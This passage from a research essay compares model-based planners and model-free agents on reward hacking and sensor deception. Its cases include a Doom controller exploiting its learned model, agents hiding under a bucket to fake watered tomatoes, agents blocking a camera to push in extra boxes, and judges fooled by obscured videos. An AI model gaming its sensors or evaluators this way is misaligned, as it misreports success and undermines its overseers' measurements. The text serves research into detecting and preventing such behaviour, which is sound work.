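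It also proposes a test that could tell them apart. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated container, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it expected the developers to withdraw it afterwards. But the model may not believe the offer. If developers then trained against the bad result, it might learn only to distrust such offers.

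### What having a model still predicts

For a small policy trained on a single task, knowing whether the agent is model-based or model-free helps predict whether it will pursue its reward signal. A network without memory can't follow the reward when the levers swap. The DRC learned to plan toward targets, but without representing the full reward, whereas MuZero is designed to use predicted reward when choosing actions.

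The distinction between model-based planners and model-free policies predicts less once a policy can infer what earns reward from its inputs or earlier training. The model-free plant robot had to find the trick with the picture by accident. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained found its loopholes without any hints, presumably because it had read a great deal of code. A plant robot built on a similar model might think of the picture before ever touching one, which only the planner could do in the earlier comparison.

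Whether the policy would then prefer the picture depends more on its training than on whether it has an explicit model. When varied tasks share only the evaluator, the policy benefits from learning what the evaluator accepts, and a faulty evaluator rewards it for acting on that knowledge. Training on one task with an accurate reward gives neither incentive, and the same is true of a planner's reward predictor.

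An explicit model makes the preference easier to inspect. An engineer can give MuZero's reward predictor the latent state for a picture placed over the camera lens and read the predicted reward. Taufeeque and colleagues had to examine every channel of the DRC by hand to learn how the network compared two routes. In the study by Beigi and colleagues, direct questions to a language model revealed loopholes that its written reasoning often left out, but they couldn't show whether the model wanted the reward.

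## Does planning lead agents to futures that exist only in their model?

Some of a planner's reward predictions will be wrong. The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a plan can rank highest because it is good or because the model overrates it. Random errors would do little harm if the planner chose its plans at random instead.

### The best of many guesses

Suppose every plan open to the plant robot is really worth 5, and each predicted score is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high. The highest of 10 scores will average about 6.5, the highest of 1,000 about 8.2 and the highest of a million about 9.9.

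The robot loses nothing here because all its plans are equally good, but it does lose when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose it has ten familiar ways of watering, each worth 6, which the model predicts with errors of 0.1. It can also consider unfamiliar plans, each worth 4, with errors of 1. The best familiar plan scores about 6.15. If the search looks at 10 unfamiliar plans, there is about a 15% chance that at least one beats that score. With 100 unfamiliar plans the chance is about 80%, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. With the same model, a larger search therefore makes the robot more likely to choose a worse plan.

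A forum essay, *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, gives an example from chess. When two strong programs play each other, both sometimes estimate that they are slightly ahead. Each steers towards positions it rates highly, so the game tends to reach the positions where their evaluations differ most. MuZero's policy prior limits this effect by keeping most of the search on familiar actions.

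### A game without fireballs

The standard example of a planner misled by its own model comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), in which an agent trained inside a learned model of a level from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The model learned from recordings of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die. A small controller then trained entirely on the model's predictions.

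The controller found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. At the lowest noise setting, this policy survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the learned game but only 193 in the real one. Random play survived for an average of 210 steps in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game's flaws harder to exploit by adding randomness to the model's predictions. With a moderate amount, the controller averaged 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one, above the 750 needed to count as solving it. With more randomness, the real score fell to 753. They also point out that the controller received the model's hidden state as input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Dreamer's actor also trains on its model's latent states.

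*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game", which is a fair summary. The controller had learned to rely on a trick that didn't work in the real game. Nothing interfered with a sensor, and the game's screen showed every fireball.

### How accurate a model has to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this kind of failure into a definition. Let T be the environment's true transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, and let T′ be the learned one. J_T(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π under T. The two models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

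J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

For the plant robot, π might be walking to the tap and π′ waiting for the empty can to refill itself. The definition concerns only the order of the policies, so a model with tiny errors could still be exploitable if they put two policies in the wrong order. A model that halved the value of every policy would be very inaccurate but not exploitable, because the order would stay the same.

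The paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. The set has to contain an open subset, which means it includes at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies in the same order as the real environment does and models that give every policy the same value.

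The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two models must rank all the policies in the same order. The result still holds when the agent is restricted to policies within a fixed margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic ones.

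Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps with reward hacking but may not stop it from exploiting errors in its transition model. Skalse and colleagues showed in a 2022 paper that, apart from a degenerate case, every reward function has a useful substitute that never reverses the order of two policies on a given finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim about transition models. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, but changing a transition probability affects everything that follows, so value depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way.

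The paper also shows that for any exploitable pair of policies, some wrong reward function would reverse their order in the true environment too. So if a robot stands beside an empty can, that choice alone can't show whether the robot expects the can to refill or has learned a reward for standing there.

These results say nothing about how much the agent loses. A relaxed definition counts a reversal only if each model prefers its own choice by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can happen if

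1/(1 − γ) ≤ H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps whose rewards count. δ is the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as half the total absolute difference between its predicted probabilities and the true ones. The paper calls H the safe horizon.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps and the highest possible value is 10. To rule out reversals larger than a tenth of that value, the model's error can't exceed about 1.2% in any situation. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the effective horizon is 333 steps, and the same limit on reversals, as a fraction of the highest possible value, allows an error of only about 0.03%. A learned model of a house seems very unlikely to be that accurate about every action in every situation.

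But this is a worst-case guarantee. Failing to meet it doesn't mean that a large reversal exists, or that a search would find one. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, using three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found small differences. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, but cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

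The theory also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and its definitions of exploitation and the safe horizon assume that the reward function is the same in both models. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes using preferences to repair exploited models, deals only with predictions of what happens next. Errors in the reward predictor matter more for the plant robot's picture. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on the same large policy sets, almost any imperfect reward function also ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but its safe horizon doesn't cover such errors.

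### Rejecting impossible targets

An agent can check each imagined state and reject those it can't reach, instead of making the whole model more accurate. Zhao and colleagues built a small grid game to test this. The agent has to cross a field of lava traps, collect a sword and a shield, and then fight a monster. If it reaches the monster without both items, the episode ends. The game is simple enough for the experimenters to calculate exactly which states the agent can reach.

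They call a target permanently infeasible if no agent could ever reach it, such as a board with no agent on it. They call a real state temporarily infeasible if the agent can't reach it from its current state, such as being without the sword after picking it up.

In one set of tests, about 3% of the targets that the model proposed were permanently infeasible and about 5% were temporarily infeasible. One of the planners tested, LEAP, builds a chain of up to three subgoals. At these rates, a random chain of three would contain at least one infeasible subgoal about 22% of the time. The rate could be higher for the chains LEAP chooses, because it compares hundreds and keeps those that look shortest, and a chain that passes through an infeasible state may look shorter than any real route. LEAP failed so often on 12×12 boards that Zhao and colleagues reported its results on 8×8 boards instead.

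Their remedy is a feasibility evaluator, a network that estimates how many steps D the agent needs to get from a state s to a target g. After each real step to a new state s′, it updates

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D is 0 once the agent reaches the target, and infinite if the episode ends first. If the agent can never reach the target, repeated updates raise the estimate of D without limit. The planner can then reject that target.

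This works only if the evaluator trains on impossible targets as well as possible ones. An evaluator trained only on targets the agent had reached would not learn to give high estimates. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the planner's own model.

With the evaluator, LEAP and another planner, Skipper, made fewer plans that depended on impossible targets and did better on unfamiliar boards. Skipper originally had its own estimates of whether it could reach each target, but they were much less accurate for the impossible ones. The evaluator also helped Dyna, a method that trains its value function on single imagined steps. When Dyna ignored imagined steps that the evaluator gave less than a 5% chance of being possible, its values moved closer to the correct ones.

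These results come from small grid games. Zhao and colleagues also built a version of the method for DreamerV2 but didn't have enough computing power to produce results, and they only suggest how the method might work for MuZero.

For the plant robot, an evaluator of this kind could reject the plan in which the can refills itself, but probably not the plan to hang the picture, because the robot really can reach a view of wet plants in three moves. If it uses the camera image to judge whether it has reached its goal, the picture counts as success. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines delusions as obviously false beliefs that an agent can't reject. The robot that hangs the picture needn't have any delusions, because it correctly predicts what its camera will show.

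### Imagined videos that fool their judges

Some newer planners and training methods predict the future as video and use a separate network to judge it. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes systems in which a vision-language model assigns rewards to the generated frames, and warns that these judges can hallucinate too. *Wan-R1* (2026) used such a judge to decide whether generated videos solved a maze, and found that training exploited the judge's mistakes. The paper argues that learned judges are more vulnerable with video than with text, because video has so many dimensions and varies continuously.

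Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, used two general-purpose reward models to train models that generate videos of robots. The reward models gave high scores to some videos in which the robot didn't do its task. These videos hid defects behind blur, shadows or other objects, showed hardly any movement, simplified the background, or broke the laws of physics while appearing to follow the instructions. One video with an obscured view scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

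Li and colleagues' replacement judge describes what happens in a video before it receives the instructions, so the instructions are less likely to bias the description. It then checks the description against a fixed list of requirements, and gives no reward if the task failed or if the video doesn't show enough to tell. They tested it on 60 clips that an automatic labeller had marked as failures or as impossible to judge. Both general-purpose models gave all 60 some reward. The new judge rewarded none of them when run on one language model and three when run on another. Without the rule that a failed task earns nothing, it rewarded 48 and 51, respectively.

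The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models, which may rarely give anything a score of exactly zero. Li and colleagues also used these clips while developing their judge, so it may do worse on new ones. They trained a video generator, not a robot that chooses its actions, so the experiment shows that optimisation can find imagined scenes that a judge scores too highly, but not that a planner would act on them.

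The videos with obscured views are the closest to the plant robot's trick. A judge that withholds reward when the video shows too little would give none for a covered lens. But a good picture of wet plants would still earn reward, because it clearly shows what looks like success.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Another common remedy makes the planner avoid whatever its model is unsure about. Developers train an ensemble, which is several versions of the same model. The versions tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to disagree elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general formula for penalising disagreement:

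r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The MOPO method subtracts a penalty like this, while MOReL plans in a pessimistic version of the environment that discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar states.

Suppose five versions of the plant robot's reward predictor assign the picture rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, the robot hangs the picture if the picture's predicted reward is above about 0.82, so it does so without a penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty lowers the score to 0.7 and the robot keeps watering.

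The penalty applies equally to an unfamiliar but better way of watering. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pessimism suits an agent learning from fixed recordings, because it can't test its guesses. An agent that can still gather data usually raises its estimates where it is uncertain, to encourage exploration. With a bonus the same size as the penalty, the picture would score 1.1, so the same disagreement would attract an exploring robot.

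Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate a drawback of pessimism with a choice between two levers. One lever gives a reward half the time, and the training data contain only that lever. Their ensemble was about ten times as uncertain about the other one. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent never pulls the unfamiliar lever, even if it always gives a reward. They instead treat each version of the model as a possible world and train an agent with memory to do well on average across them. That agent tries the unfamiliar lever briefly, then settles on whichever is better.

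NEUBAY, a full method developed from this idea, routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps ahead and stops early if the ensemble's predictions differ too much. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven.

Such long imagined sequences don't contradict the safe-horizon result, because the two concern different quantities. The safe horizon limits how much the distant future counts, which depends on the discount factor. Ni and colleagues change how many steps the model imagines before the value function estimates the rest. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value function's estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256. They found that this estimate was the main source of overestimation once they removed the penalties, so imagining more steps made the total more accurate, provided the model's errors didn't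 grow too large.

Both the penalty and the early stopping depend on the ensemble detecting where its predictions are wrong. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates may be unreliable far from the training data, and that fixed penalties need careful tuning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more pessimistic training on fixed data increased reward hacking when language models later learned from new experience.

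The predictors in an ensemble may also agree on a wrong answer. If all five reward predictors learned that images of wet plants bring reward, they may all predict a reward of exactly 1 for the picture. The standard deviation is then 0, so changing λ has no effect.

### From model errors to deceived sensors

None of these errors shows that a planner has the goal of deceiving its sensors. A robot that waits for its watering can to refill is wrong about the can, and it would make the same mistake if its only goal were wet soil.

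However, searching for high predicted rewards can lead a robot to unusual sensor readings. Its reward predictor learned from ordinary views of the room and may never have processed glare on the lens, a close-up of green wallpaper or a half-covered camera, so its predictions for these views are partly arbitrary. A wide search will favour whichever of them happens to score highest. This can happen even if the predictor scores wet and dry plants correctly in every ordinary view.

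When a robot tries a view that its predictor overrates, the experience corrects the prediction only if the reward program doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose the search finds 100 such views, and the reward program also overrates five of them. A robot that tries them all will give up 95 and keep seeking the five that still earn high reward. Ordinary model errors could therefore lead a planner to real delusions that it wasn't looking for. Nobody knows what fraction of overrated views would survive this test in practice, but it might be high, because the predictor learned by imitating the reward program and may share its mistakes.

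### Can a planner know that its model is wrong?

*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* claims that a planner may go on maximising predicted reward within its model even when the model contains the information that its predictions differ from reality. The planner would also use its current model to decide whether to correct that model.

In the essay's example, designers give an agent a false prediction that forbidden actions lead to disaster, and they exempt this prediction from correction. The agent can work out that the prediction is false and that it could remove it. But according to its current model, removing the prediction would lead to forbidden actions and therefore to disaster, so its search rejects the plan.

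This is possible only if different parts of the agent disagree, because a single prediction can't show the can both refilling and staying empty. For example, with λ at 0, the plant robot can calculate that the predictors in its ensemble disagree about the picture by 0.2 and still give the picture a score of 0.9. Similarly, the evaluator that Zhao and colleagues added to Dyna helped because Dyna ignored the steps the evaluator rejected. It would have changed nothing if it had only recorded its rejections. The essay is right that information about an error doesn't change a plan unless the design uses that information in the score.

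The claim is less convincing for MuZero and DreamerV3, because neither chooses whether to correct its model. Training corrects the model whenever new experience contradicts a prediction, regardless of which plans the search favors. The example in the essay works only because the designers have switched this correction off for one belief. Dreamer 4 is closer to that example, since its world model stays fixed while the policy trains in imagination. A planner that keeps learning can still preserve an error by avoiding places that would reveal it, even if it hasn't detected the error. One reply to the essay adds that people and companies also have poor models, and manage by trying things and learning from the results.

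The essay's own suggested remedy is to make the model account for the search. In the example where every plan is worth 5, a planner that has compared 1,000 plans could subtract about 3.2 from the winning score, which would bring it back to about 5. This correction is easy when the size of the errors is known, but a planner in an unfamiliar situation would have to estimate that size too.

Suppose a Dreamer robot's latent state already represents the dry soil, but its reward predictor still gives the scene a 1. Better knowledge of the world wouldn't stop the robot from hanging the picture, because the error would be in how it scores its predictions, not in the predictions.

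## What have experiments with deceivable sensors shown?

Most experiments that let agents deceive their sensors use small grid games, in which the experimenters can always check the true state. Both planners and model-free agents have deceived their sensors in these games, but the planners knew the rules from the start. None of the experiments gives a learned planner and a model-free policy the same experience and compares their choices.

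### A tile that sets the reward

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small versions of AIXI that run in a web browser. One of them searches a maze for a dispenser, a square that gives reward, and keeps a probability for each place the dispenser could be. It plans six steps ahead with Monte Carlo tree search.

Aslanides added a square that lets the agent alter its own sensors, so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶. At first the agent looked for the dispenser as usual. Once it was within six steps of the new square, it abandoned the search and went straight there. After it arrived, every action brought the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

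This is what Ring and Orseau's theory predicts for a reward-maximising agent, but it is a demonstration without success rates. Like the theory, it doesn't explain how the agent comes to believe the trick will work. The agent headed for the square before it had stepped on it, so its model must already have included the square's effect. The size of the reward also made the choice easier, since even an agent that gave the square a one-in-a-trillion chance of working would expect about 10,000 from a single step there.

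In the same thesis, Aslanides tested a model-free Q-learning agent that acted at random 5% of the time, but in a maze without the sensor square. The agent rarely found even the dispenser within 200 steps. If the maze had included the sensor square, the agent might have missed that too, but only because it explored poorly.

### Tomatoes under a bucket

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of safety tests, including a game similar to the plant robot's situation. The agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their squares, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered. One square puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. A score hidden from the agent counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

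If an agent started with every tomato wet and spent a whole 100-step episode under the bucket, it would receive the maximum reward at every step, but each tomato would be wet only about 31% of the time on average.

Leike and colleagues trained two model-free agents for a million steps each. A2C adjusts a policy directly, while Rainbow learns how valuable each action is. Both learned to earn high reward by using the bucket but did badly on the hidden score. The paper plots these scores without printing the numbers, and it leaves out the worst quarter of each agent's 20 training runs. If "worst" meant lowest reward, then in some of the omitted runs the agent may never have learned to use the bucket.

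Model-free agents can therefore come to prefer a delusion without explicit planning. The bucket was easy to find by accident, because the agent only had to walk onto a square, and Rainbow began by acting completely at random and phased this out over 900,000 steps. A trick that needed a precise sequence of moves would have been a harder test.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the game can seem unfair, since the agent has no obvious way to know that the bucket isn't a clever solution, like a sprinkler. The agent can't tell from the rewards alone, but when it leaves the bucket, the dry tomatoes reappear, which wouldn't happen if a sprinkler had watered them. An agent with a memory could learn the difference, and learning it would help a world model predict images. Both agents in the experiment used networks without memory.

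Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these games into text and gave them to four language models with no further training. In tomato watering, the average scores over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps were:

| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
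| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible observed score is about 55 and the highest possible hidden score is about 15. The gaps suggest that three of the models spent some time under the bucket, though GPT-5-mini probably wasn't there for most of the episode, since its observed score is only a quarter of the maximum.

It is hard to infer a preference from these numbers because the prompts didn't state the goal or explain what earned reward. A model could have walked onto the bucket just to see what it did. Likewise, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's equal scores may mean that it never came across the bucket. In another of the games, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score because it mistook an off switch for an item to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but not on tomato watering.

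*AI Finds A Way* mentions an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. This resembles the bucket, since the hallucinations presumably changed what the agent perceived without changing what it had achieved, but the example is an anecdote rather than a controlled test.

### Blocking the camera

In Camera Dropbox, the game from *MONA*, the agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row is aimed at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first one too.

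Each box earns 1 and each step costs 0.01, so the second box is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An episode lasts only 50 steps, so an agent that knows the rules and counts all future rewards should block the camera whenever it has time to finish.

The experimenters first used value iteration, a planning method that works backwards from later rewards using the exact rules of the game. They varied how many steps of reward the agent counted, from 1 to 50, and gave it a bonus for actions that an overseer would expect to lead to the intended result. When the agent counted only the next step, it did the task properly. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added noise to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still did the task well without cheating.

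The same team also trained agents with PPO, a model-free method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the team's released data. Ordinary PPO cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, PPO never cheated and did the task 99.9% of the time.

This is the closest of these experiments to a comparison of planning with model-free learning, and both approaches led to cheating. But value iteration started with a perfect model of the game and PPO started with none, so the results can't show which would find the trick sooner from the same experience. They do suggest that the horizon matters a great deal whether or not the agent has a model. (In the PPO runs, the approval bonus may also have contributed.)

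A short horizon wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from stepping under the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes. If the agent is already beside the bucket, that one step makes every tomato look watered. *MONA* acknowledges that its method doesn't prevent tricks this short, so the overseer would have to disapprove of the step.

Heath also replaced the accurate overseer with learned ones. The best of these runs had no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that is bad at pushing boxes will rarely manage to block the camera, so a low cheating rate means little unless the agent can also do the task.

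### Agents drawn to noise

An agent can also get stuck in front of a display that fakes nothing. Some curiosity-driven agents earn a bonus for observations that they failed to predict:

surprise = −log₂ P(o)

Here P(o) is the probability the agent gave to observation o. A screen that turns black or white at random is always worth 1 bit of surprise per step, while a familiar room is worth nothing. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It shows what can happen when an objective depends only on observations, although the screen really is unpredictable and so isn't a delusion.

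Aslanides tested two agents of this kind, one using the formula above and the other using a similar score with an upper limit. The dispenser in their maze gave a reward at random on 75% of steps and was the only source of noise. When the agents' model allowed for just one dispenser, both agents stayed on it indefinitely once they found it. After 200 steps they had explored about 66% of the maze, averaged over 50 runs.

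A third agent used a later approach, which rewards information gain:

gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

H is the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. Once the agent knows where the dispenser is and how often it gives a reward, the agent learns nothing from another reward. This agent explored 77% of the maze. With a model that treated each square separately, so that finding one dispenser didn't rule out others, it explored 99%, compared with 87% and 73% for the other two agents.

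Information gain defines the objective in terms of the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations, much as Hibbard's proposal does for utility. The disagreement bonus in ProbDreamer can work similarly, because models that have all learned that a screen is random will predict the same probabilities for it. Neither method would stop the plant robot from hanging its picture for reward, since both change only what counts as informative to the agent.

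The two noise-seeking agents also earned more reward than a planner that was trying to maximise reward. The maze's only source of noise was also its only source of reward, so staying there for the noise also earned the most reward. Aslanides couldn't explain why the reward-maximising planner did so much worse. An observer who watched only this maze could easily have concluded that the noise-seeking agents were pursuing reward.

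### The missing experiments

No one appears to have published a test of MuZero or Dreamer on tomato watering, Camera Dropbox or a similar game. None of the experiments above includes a goal-image planner or TD-MPC2, which searches for actions using learned predictions of reward and value, but it is less certain that no one has tested these on such games.

The results for other agents can't fill this gap, because AIXIjs and value iteration started with knowledge that MuZero and Dreamer would have to learn, and A2C, Rainbow and PPO have no explicit model to search.

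*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tested DreamerV3 and a model-free PPO agent with memory for 1,000 episodes each in several small grid worlds, none of which had a sensor the agent could fool. Without demonstrations, DreamerV3 succeeded every time in the two simplest rooms, but never in the harder tasks with lava, a locked door or four connected rooms. When it started from demonstrations, it succeeded in 39%, 87% and 91% of episodes on those three tasks, respectively. The results show that a comparison of how agents fool their sensors would need enough training, or some demonstrations, for every agent to learn the intended task first.

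### How a fair comparison could work

The plant robot's house would make a suitable test if researchers built it as a grid game. Every agent would receive the same camera images, and the same program would compute reward from them. The researchers would record the state of the soil separately. The robot could also hang a blank card over the lens, just as it could hang the picture, but the card would earn no reward. If a planner often hung the card, it would probably be acting on errors in its model, and its choice of the picture would then be weaker evidence about its goals.

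The comparison needs at least five agents:

- MuZero with its normal search
- the same trained MuZero, acting from its policy prior without search
- a MuZero network that never used search, even in training
- Dreamer
- a model-free policy with memory and a network of similar size

Using both the second and third agents separates the effect of search during training from its effect at test time. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero gains most from search during training, so switching search off only at test time would leave much of its influence in place.

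All five should get the same number of real steps. Some may learn faster than others, so the experimenters should also compare them at points where they water the plants equally well. Otherwise, a difference in cheating might only reflect a difference in skill.

An experiment could treat the picture in three ways during training. It could leave the picture out until the test. It could make the picture available with its false reward, so that any agent could find the trick and learn from it. Or it could sometimes let the robot find the picture already hanging, but not train the reward and value predictions on those steps. In the third case, Dreamer could learn how the picture changes the camera's view without learning what reward it brings. MuZero would learn little from those steps unless its designers also trained it to reconstruct images.

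After training, the experimenters would freeze the agents and make them choose between a room of wet plants that gives no reward and a room where the picture continues to produce rewards. Before the choice, the agents would need some experience with a warning lamp that shows when the camera is disconnected from the reward program. Otherwise, they might choose the wet plants because they expected a reward.

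But that experience also teaches the agents that wet plants can be worth nothing. A gentler test would give the same reward in both rooms and move the wet plants further away, one step at a time. An agent that cared only about reward wouldn't walk any further for the wet plants, but one that had learned to care about them might, and the extra distance would roughly measure how much it cared.

The number of separately trained agents matters more than the number of choices each one makes. If each agent always repeats its own choice of room, 1,000 choices from ten agents contain only ten independent results. If five agents chose each room, the 95% margin of error on the share choosing either room would be about 31 percentage points.

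For MuZero, the experimenters should vary the number of simulations, the maximum search depth and the strength of the prior. They could weaken the prior by mixing it with equal probabilities for all n actions:

P′(a) = (1 − β)P(a) + β/n

With five actions and β at 0.4, every action gets a probability of at least 8%. This is just enough for a 50-simulation search to try the first move towards the picture in the earlier example. Cheating does not necessarily increase steadily with search depth. *MONA* gives a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second step is misleading. The experimenters should therefore test several depths, not just one shallow and one deep.

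Different results would point to different causes:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All the agents choose the picture equally often after earning reward from it in training | The shared reward signal explains the preference better than planning does |
| The planners choose a picture that never earned reward in training, but the model-free policy doesn't | The planners' predictions extend the preference to a new trick |
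| MuZero chooses the picture only when its search is on | Search at the moment of acting produces the choice |
| MuZero chooses it with search on or off, but the version trained without search doesn't | Earlier searches have taught the policy to choose it |
| MuZero chooses it only after the experimenters weaken the prior | The prior was keeping the search away from the trick |
| The model-free policy chooses it more often than the planners do | Planning, or the model learned for it, may help the agent tell the picture from real success |

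The results would be hardest to interpret if no agent chose the picture. The experimenters could then check what reward the planners predicted for it. A high prediction would suggest that the search had failed to find the trick or that the prior had kept the planner from choosing it. If the prediction was low, they would still have to check that the model correctly predicted how the picture changes the camera's view, because a robot whose model predicts that the camera will still show dry plants has no reason to hang the picture, whatever its goal.
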